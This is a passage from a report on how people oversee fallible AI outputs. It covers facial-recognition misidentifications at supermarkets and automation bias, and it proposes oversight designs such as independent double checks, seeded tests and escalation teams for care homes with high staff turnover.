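If all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false and staff failed on only nine of them, they would have caught roughly 98 percent of the software's errors. If they failed on all 117 of Sagen's cases, they would have caught roughly 78 percent. Even the lower figure is far better than the very experienced radiologists managed with wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment, though comparing two photographs is a very different task. Both figures could be too high, because some of the 534 alerts may have involved people who left before anyone could check, or may have been correct matches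 that staff wrongly rejected.

### Whose mistake it was

Scarlatti attributed all nine misidentifications to a failure in the human process. That explanation seems incomplete, because staff could only wrongly accept a match that the software had suggested. Consumer NZ says the first five cases followed an incorrect match by the software. According to Sagen, the Privacy Commissioner also found that the failure to check for low-quality watchlist pictures contributed to one serious misidentification.

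In the best-known case, staff at a supermarket in Rotorua ordered a Māori woman to leave even though she had shown them identification, as Consumer NZ reports. Better skill at comparing faces might have prevented this, but staff also trusted the alert over her identification, which was better evidence than a photograph. The woman told RNZ (2024) that she had never "felt so powerless". She took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, arguing that the technology was discriminatory, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025).

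The trial cannot show whether ethnicity played a part in the misidentifications, because Foodstuffs did not record the ethnicity of the people involved. In its *FRT Inquiry* (2025), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner points out that the software's developers had not trained it on New Zealand's population, so it might be biased against Māori and Pacific people. The regulator relies on human checks to reduce that risk. But people can also be biased when they compare faces, and the FTC faulted Rite Aid for leaving this out of its staff training.

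### What changed during the trial

Foodstuffs raised the threshold for an alert from a 90 percent to a 92.5 percent likelihood of a match. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner says this made misidentification less likely and helped manage the "computer says yes" risk, which is close to automation bias. Foodstuffs North Island reports that it responded to the misidentifications by giving staff further training and changing how they verified matches.

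A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts, but the software then misses more of the people it is meant to identify. When false alerts are rarer, staff may also become more inclined to believe an alert and check it less carefully.

Foodstuffs made several changes, and the trial had only nine known misidentifications, so it would be hard to tell which changes helped, if any.

Despite these errors, Scarlatti estimated that facial recognition had reduced serious harm in the trial stores by 16 percent, or about 100 incidents, including assaults and abuse. It attributed about half of this reduction to staff approaching repeat offenders. Sagen objects that the stores without the technology stopped reporting regularly, so the evaluation had to rely on changes over time. The Privacy Commissioner concluded that the trial complied with the Privacy Act, and the safeguards were key to that finding.

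### "Human error" at Sainsbury's

The British supermarket chain Sainsbury's had a facial recognition system from the company Facewatch in 55 stores by July 2026. It planned to install the system in up to 150 more stores before Christmas, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026). A trained manager has to review each potential match.

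On 6 August 2026, Matt Arnold scanned his shopping and his loyalty card at a self-service checkout in the East Dulwich store in London. Asian Trader reports that two managers approached him while he was waiting for someone to approve his alcohol. They told him the shop could not serve him because of an incident earlier in the week, and asked him to leave. Facewatch told him the next day that this was a mistake, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected*.

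Both companies blamed human error. Sainsbury's apologised, suspended the system at that store and said employees had mishandled a valid alert, according to Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026). If the alert was valid, it was presumably about somebody else, and staff picked out the wrong customer. As in Rotorua, they had another way to check, since the accused man's loyalty card could have helped to identify him.

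A similar mistake had happened earlier in the year at the chain's Elephant and Castle store. Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition* reports that Facewatch had no alerts associated with the man staff removed. A second person checking the pictures on the screen would not necessarily have prevented either mistake, because the pictures may have matched.

Sainsbury's says the system is 99.98 percent accurate. If that meant it wrongly flagged 0.02 percent of the faces it scanned, the 226 million scans in New Zealand would have produced about 45,000 false alerts, so the figure probably measures something else. It does not cover what staff do after a correct alert. Calling a mistake at that stage "human error" blames shop staff, which fits Elish's work on crumple zones, even though a manager can make that mistake only if the company has chosen a process that lets one quick judgement lead to an ejection.

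### Does experience help people compare faces?

Comparing the faces of strangers is difficult even for people who do it for a living. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested officers who issue passports. When the officers compared a person in front of them with a photograph, they accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed somebody else. In another test they did no better than students. Accuracy varied widely between officers, and some were very accurate, but it was not related to length of service or training.

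In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (2019), Towler, Kemp and colleagues found that one-hour and half-day courses did not make people more accurate at matching faces, although 93 percent of the trainees believed they had improved. Rite Aid's one to two hours of training might therefore not have made its employees much better at this, even if all of them had attended. The training could still have taught them that the system makes mistakes, that they should ask for identification, and that they should not act on a blurred picture.

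The passport research is an exception to the pattern among radiologists, where more experienced readers were harder to mislead. One possible reason is that passport officers seldom find out when they have accepted the wrong photograph, so ten years in the job may give them few chances to learn from mistakes. If the same holds in shops, replacing a long-serving worker with a newcomer does little, on average, to reduce a store's ability to compare strangers' faces.

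When a long-serving worker leaves, the shop loses somebody who knows the customers. The man removed at Elephant and Castle was a regular shopper there, according to Asian Trader. A worker who had served him for two years might have told the managers that they had the wrong man, whereas a newcomer would have had only the picture to go on. Turnover could thus make oversight worse even if new staff match faces just as well, although no study of shop alerts appears to have tested this.

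### Training, procedure and turnover

The two chains that regulators examined differed in much more than training.

| | Rite Aid | Foodstuffs trial |
|---|---|---|
| Check before acting | No set procedure for verifying a match | Two trained staff |
| Watchlist | Tens of thousands of people, with alerts far from the store that added them | People who had done serious harm, with a separate list for each store |
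| Training | One to two hours required, almost never recorded | Required for access, with more added after misidentifications |
| Alerts with no clear outcome | About two thirds | About 6%, by Sagen's figures |

Procedure probably explains more of the difference in results than training does. Keeping watchlists short and local prevents false alerts from reaching staff, and this works equally well however experienced the staff are. The two-person rule also pairs a newcomer with a colleague they can disagree with. But the rule only helps if staff follow it, and in New Zealand some apparently approached shoppers without the second check, even though a regulator was monitoring the trial.

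The comparison is limited because Rite Aid stopped using its system in 2020 and Foodstuffs began its trial in 2024, with different software. Foodstuffs also knew that the Privacy Commissioner would publish a report on what its staff did, which gave it a strong reason to be careful. A chain that copied Foodstuffs' rules without that scrutiny might get worse results.

Turnover is even harder to assess, because these accounts do not connect the mistakes to how long the workers had been in their jobs. Staff records from the 25 New Zealand stores would not have helped much, because there were only nine misidentifications. If turnover made no difference, the half of the stores with the highest turnover would still have made six or more of them about one time in four. High-turnover stores may also be busier or have more violent customers, which could raise the number of errors by itself.

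A larger chain could learn more by recording who checked each alert, how long that person had worked in the store and whether the match was right. If Sainsbury's expands facial recognition to about 205 stores and its staff make mistakes at the rate Scarlatti found in New Zealand, they would mistakenly approach about 125 people a year. With that many cases, a doubling of errors in high-turnover stores would be hard to attribute to chance.

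## Oversight designs for a changing staff

The New Zealand supermarkets and Rite Aid both relied on ordinary shop staff, so the supermarkets seem to have caught more false alerts mainly because of how they organised the checking. A care home that can't keep its aides for long could likewise change what it asks them to do. Six designs are worth considering, and a home would probably need to combine several because each has gaps.

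### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

In this design, the worker reviews the case, records an answer, and only then sees the AI's output. If the two differ, the worker reviews the case again before deciding. This is meant to stop the worker from using the AI's answer as a starting point.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an early test in which 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified it correctly 75 percent of the time. Its suggestion appeared at once in some rounds, while in others participants first had to record their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

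When the AI was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient 8 percent of the time if they saw its suggestion at once, 27 percent if one of the three obstacles came first, and 49 percent with no AI at all. The obstacles restored a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions. Over all rounds, including those where the AI was right, they made no significant difference. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three obstacles, so the result doesn't show what recording an answer achieves by itself. Participants tended to dislike the designs that protected them best. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, only participants who enjoy mental effort clearly benefited.

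A newer trial tested the order directly. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to judge classroom scenarios before seeing AI advice, after seeing it, or without any. For each scenario, the trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. The table gives the share who got both right.

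| | Judged first | Saw the AI's advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Correct advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first did about as well as those who had no AI. The one-point loss with correct advice could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a larger loss. Half of the advice was misleading, far more than a useful product would give. At face value, the figures in the table imply that judging first helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 6 percent of the time, assuming all mistakes matter equally.

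People who judge a case before seeing the AI's view can still be swayed by its errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiography students interpreted images first, yet their accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points when the AI was wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three interventions of this general kind failed to reduce the AI's influence.

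If workers see the AI's answer only when it contradicts theirs, they get no warning when they make the same mistake as the AI. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 online participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man. In one condition, they saw the AI's answer only if they had answered differently. When the AI was wrong and they disagreed with it, they kept their correct answer 84 percent of the time. But in about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, they had already made the same error and so got no warning. Overall, they did no better than when the AI's answer appeared from the start.

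Having aides record their own observations before they see the AI's output suits slower outputs, but not fall alerts, because the alert is how the aide learns that something may have happened. Before opening a message about a resident's heart rate, for example, an aide could record how the resident seemed at supper, which might take a minute. A newcomer who doesn't know what is normal may write "fine" for everyone, so the form should ask about things anyone can see, such as whether the resident finished her meal or had to stop for breath on the way to the bathroom.

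### Independent double checks

In an independent double check, two people examine the same evidence separately, then compare answers. If each misses 20 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 4 percent of errors (0.2 × 0.2).

Now suppose that half of all misses have a cause that affects both checkers, such as a blurred photograph. Of 100 errors, the first checker misses 20. The second also misses the ten with the shared cause and a fifth of the other ten, or two more. So 12 percent of errors get past both checkers, three times the 4 percent expected if their misses were independent.

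Two checkers can also reject more correct outputs than one. If each wrongly rejects 4 percent and one objection is enough, the pair wrongly rejects almost 8 percent. A disagreement should therefore lead to a closer look or a call to someone senior, rather than automatically cancel the output.

Hospitals have long asked two nurses to check certain medicines, but nurses sometimes skip the second check. In *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of why this happens and what might change it. Nurses who skipped checks had usually been interrupted, were too busy, couldn't find a second nurse or saw little risk. It is also unclear whether the checks prevent errors. An earlier review that the paper cites found only three good studies. One linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses did them.

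The checks are also often not independent. Zhao and colleagues warn that a record of a second check does not prove that the second nurse did it independently. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, found that the second signature had become a formality. One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that had been right on the last three shifts.

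The evidence closest to care aides comes from *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors gave an opioid in a room with planted hazards. They carried out a median of one of the seven double-check steps, and no profession did significantly better than the others.

The hardest part for a new aide is disagreeing with a senior colleague. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's work. A home could reduce the problem by having the newcomer record an answer before the senior colleague does, so that there is nothing to contradict. The main drawback is that this takes a second person, whom a small home may not have at night. A nurse elsewhere could check a photograph of a pill dispenser, though a misleading photograph will mislead both checkers.

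### Seeded tests that measure the home

A seeded test is a known error that an employer puts into the normal workflow to see whether overseers catch it. Airports have used such tests for years because real guns and bombs are so rare in baggage that screeners get little practice, and people are worse at spotting things they seldom see. At many airports, software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners learn whether they caught it, and the airport records their scores. At many airports covered by EU rules, a screener who scores too low must retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

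*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of fake threat images on average. Fifty-one screeners then rated 600 of the images for realism. About a third looked unrealistic, because either the weapon was badly placed or the scene was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A high detection rate means less if screeners can recognise the fakes. The study did not measure whether the tests made screeners better at finding real weapons.

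Those screeners had an average of almost nine years' experience, long enough for individual scores to be meaningful. An aide who stays 13 weeks and gets one test a week produces only 13 results. If the pass mark were 10, an aide who truly catches 80 percent of errors would fail about one time in four, and one who catches 60 percent would pass about one time in six.

The 50-aide home as a whole gets 50 results a week, or 650 in those 13 weeks. That is enough to estimate the home's catch rate to within about three percentage points, though the margin is somewhat wider because results from the same aide tend to be alike. At 100 percent turnover, about 11 of the original 50 aides would have left by the end, but this matters little because the home wants to know what its current staff, training and equipment catch together. The home could also separate the results of aides with under three months'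 tenure. It would have about 140 such results, enough to reveal a large gap between newcomers and everyone else.

If the catch rate fell, the home would look first for a cause that affects everybody, such as a confusing new screen or too few people on night shifts. Punishing individuals based on 13 results would be unfair, and staff would soon warn each other about the tests.

New workers don't have to do anything extra for the tests, but somebody has to write 50 believable errors a week and make sure that none of them causes harm. AI-written visit notes are a good place to plant errors, because the software can reveal the error when the worker tries to sign the note, before anyone relies on it. Planting errors in real medication records is too risky. The home doesn't need to invent false fall alarms, since it already gets about 70 a week. To test whether staff notice falls that the sensors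 miss, it could leave a weighted dummy on the floor of an empty room and record how long staff take to find it.

### A small team to call

A new aide needs much less knowledge to recognise a doubtful case than to resolve it, so in this design the aide reports what they saw to a small team of experienced staff, who can look up the resident's history, decide what to do and call back. The team also looks for patterns, such as one sensor that produces half of the doubtful alerts.

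Having several people on the team protects it against turnover. At the 44 percent annual turnover typical of registered nurses in American homes, a single expert has about a 36 percent chance of leaving within a year. If four nurses share the role and leave independently, the chance that all four leave within a year is under 2 percent. They would still need to write down what they know, because the only one who stays could be the one who knows least about the sensors.

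Round-the-clock cover is expensive for a single home. Staffing one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time jobs of 40 hours, before allowing for holidays and sickness. But if aides passed on a tenth of each home's 72 weekly fall alerts, ten homes would generate only about ten such calls a day, so a chain could share one team.

Gaube and colleagues propose a layered framework that relies on calls for help, and they list unclear escalation among the risks of oversight. Research on the emergency teams that hospital staff can call when a patient gets worse might be a better guide to whether such calls prevent harm.

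The team hears only about cases that an aide questions, and a newcomer may not know enough to question a bad output. Messages that require knowledge of a resident's history should therefore go straight to the team. The arrangement will also fail if the team doesn't answer the phone, because aides will stop calling after a few attempts.

### What a better screen can do for reviewers

The team would spend much of its time reading logs. Two studies, both about teaching rather than care, suggest that this is harder to keep up than it sounds.

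*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports on workshops with 12 people who had grading experience, in two groups of three computer science students and two groups of three psychology researchers. They had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or under 15 seconds per answer. Most began by re-grading everything, then complained that this was inefficient. Some found it more satisfying to focus on borderline cases, where an AI mistake might make a student fail.

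The groups wanted a clear role, insight into the AI's reasoning, work that made a difference, and contact with colleagues and the AI. Their paper designs included filters and confidence scores. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade, to avoid encouraging people to re-grade every answer. Nobody tested whether the designs helped people catch more errors.

The other study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight tutors for three months on a German university statistics course, where 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching, each tutor reviewed at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and gave feedback on its behaviour. They found the work repetitive, felt cut off from students and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything.

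In week nine the researchers added features to the screen and used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. In questionnaires, all but one tutor reported feeling more competent afterwards, but all but one rated the work as equally or less sociable than before. They still doubted that their feedback mattered. The study had eight tutors, no comparison group and about three weeks on the new screen, so it can't establish how much the features helped. It also did not measure whether tutors caught more errors.

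The tutors gave contradictory feedback because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues point out that no interface can supply that standard. A care home has the same problem if nobody has decided what counts as a false alarm when a resident is back in bed and can't say what happened.

Faas and colleagues also warn that someone who learns from a system becomes less able to judge it independently. Several tutors liked the work because they learned from the assistant. The warning applies to newcomers in particular, since an aide who learns what is normal for a resident from the monitor's own charts has this problem from the first week.

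### Who may act alone

Another design gives workers more freedom to be cautious than to take risks. Any worker, even on their first night, may check in person, call for help or refuse to act on an output they doubt. A nurse or other qualified person must approve actions that could seriously hurt someone.

| AI output | Anyone may | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Possible fall | Go to the room and call the nurse | Switching the sensor off |
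| Dose marked as missed | Hold the repeat dose and call | Giving the repeat dose |
| Vital signs marked as normal | Ask the nurse to see the resident | Cancelling a planned check |
| Draft visit note | Correct a detail | Deleting a mention of a fall |

Stopping an AI system can be dangerous. Switching off a fall sensor leaves residents unwatched, and a delayed dose can harm someone with epilepsy or Parkinson's disease. The home has to decide in advance whether stopping or continuing is safer for each output, because a new aide can't work that out during a night shift.

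Any sailor on an aircraft carrier can halt flight operations without fear of punishment, while the Allegheny hotline required a supervisor's approval to leave the highest-scoring cases uninvestigated. Neither study measured the effect of the rule itself. In the experiment with company reports, people rejected fewer outputs when rejecting one took more work. Getting approval also takes work, so requiring it will probably discourage the action that needs approval. This is useful only if that action is more dangerous than the alternative.

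Faas and colleagues draw on a theory in which a person who approves every output out of habit provides no oversight. A nurse who had to approve closing ten false fall alarms a day would soon agree without asking, so it is better to let the aide close an alarm alone after visiting the room. The home also needs a written rule for when the nurse doesn't answer, or the aide will have to choose between breaking the rules and doing nothing.

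### Using less AI when trained staff are away

Airports stop a screener who fails the test from screening. A home could instead limit what the AI is used for on shifts without enough trained or experienced people. The nurse would check the rota before each shift and switch the AI to a reduced mode if necessary.

How often this happened would depend heavily on the rule. The table shows the share of nights on which nobody on duty would meet a tenure requirement if the home drew up the rota at random. It uses the two homes compared earlier, both with 100 percent turnover.

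| Requirement | Aides on duty | Everyone equally likely to leave | 30 aides stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One aide with over a year | 1 | 63% | 37% |
| One aide with over a year | 3 | 25% | 5% |
| One aide with over three months | 1 | 22% | 19% |
| One aide with over three months | 3 | 1% | 1% |

Managers would soon start waiving a rule that applies on a quarter of nights. A three-month rule is easier to follow, but after three months an aide often won't have encountered a fall that the sensors missed.

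The reduced mode should keep some functions on. A night shift short of experienced people is probably also short of people who can watch the corridor, and a newcomer can check most fall alerts by looking. The home could keep those alerts, send messages about health trends to the expert team and leave AI-written notes unsigned until the morning. This requires almost nothing of new workers, but they lose some of the AI's help. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether such limits prevent harm, and they would have no effect if the home counted anyone who had watched a video as trained.

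### A night shift in the 50-aide home

A single procedure could combine the six designs. For example, at the start of a shift with three aides and a nurse, the nurse would confirm that at least one aide has worked there for over three months.

In the earlier example, an alert comes from room 12 at 3:10 a.m. The nearest aide can't safely leave another resident, so the aide taps "can't leave" and the alert goes at once to the other two aides. If neither accepts it within 30 seconds, it also goes to the nurse. Nobody can close it without entering room 12.

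The aide who responds to the alarm is in their third week. At the bedside, the handset prompts the aide to record what they see before it shows how many false alarms this sensor has produced. If the resident is on the floor, the aide checks for injury without moving her and calls the nurse. If she is sitting in bed and can't explain what happened, the aide chooses "unsure". The nurse then examines her before reading the aide's entry, and the day shift sees the event recorded as unresolved rather than as a false alarm.

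The aides also check on every resident each hour, even if there have been no alerts, and record anyone they find on the floor. At 20 seconds per resident, a round of 60 takes 20 minutes, and eight rounds take two hours and 40 minutes. That is a lot of time for three people, and the rounds may wake residents, so the home might check only those who have fallen recently. In the morning, the expert team reviews the "unsure" cases and any falls that triggered no alert, and tells the aides what it found.

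In the table, "unproven" means the case for an element rests on argument or observation, though other fields may have relevant trials.

| Element | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Aide records what they see before the sensor's history appears | Tested elsewhere | Trainee teachers and online volunteers |
| Nurse examines doubtful cases separately | Tested with frontline staff | Nurses' medicine checks, with unclear benefit |
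| Weekly seeded tests in visit notes | Tested elsewhere | Airport screening, as a measure of performance |
| Team reviews cases and replies to aides | Tested elsewhere | Eight tutors, with no measure of errors caught |
| Nobody closes an alert from outside the room | Unproven | A wrongly dismissed fall costs far more than a walk |
| Hourly rounds whatever the sensors report | Unproven | The only step that finds falls without an alert |
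| Anyone may call the nurse without blame | Unproven | Observed on aircraft carriers |
| Nurse approves switching off a sensor | Unproven | Argument from the likely harm |
| Less use of AI without an experienced aide | Unproven | Argument from what newcomers can check |

The procedure as a whole is untested. A home could try it on one floor first and compare the number of falls found late there with the number on another floor, though with two falls a week this would take many months.

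### A home care worker alone

A worker in a private house has no colleagues nearby, so the procedure depends on the phone. Suppose a new worker visits a man who has a medication dispenser, a fall camera that alerts his daughter, and an agency app that drafts the visit notes.

1. Before opening the app, the worker looks at the client and the dispenser and records three things: how he seems, whether the morning dose is still there, and any sign of a fall. (Tested elsewhere.)
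2. The worker asks the client or his daughter whether the camera has sent any alerts since the last visit. (Unproven.)
3. If the app reports a missed dose but the compartment is empty, the worker does not give another. They send a photograph to the agency's on-call nurse, who records what it shows before hearing the worker's opinion. (Tested with frontline staff, in the form of nurses' checks made in person.)
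4. The worker may call an ambulance without asking anyone. Giving a repeat dose needs the nurse's approval, and the care plan lists medicines that can't wait, with a pharmacist's number in case the nurse doesn't answer. (Unproven.)
5. Before signing the AI-written note, the worker compares it with the three things recorded on arrival. Some drafts contain a planted error, which the app reveals before the note is filed. The agency pools the results across all its workers. (Tested elsewhere.)
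6. If the on-call line is closed, the agency does not send someone new to the client to a visit that depends on the dispenser's record. (Unproven.)

The first step matters most for a newcomer, because a worker who has read the app's account before meeting the client has nothing independent to compare it with. It also takes the least time, perhaps two minutes a visit, although an agency paid by the visit may not pay the worker even for that.

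The on-call nurse is the expensive part of the procedure, which fails without one. An agency with 200 workers could spread the cost across its whole staff. American workers whom clients hire directly through Medicaid often have no agency to phone, so the programme would have to provide a nurse line. Until it does, a worker who finds an empty pill compartment when the app reports a missed dose can hold off on giving another and phone a pharmacist, if a pharmacy is open.
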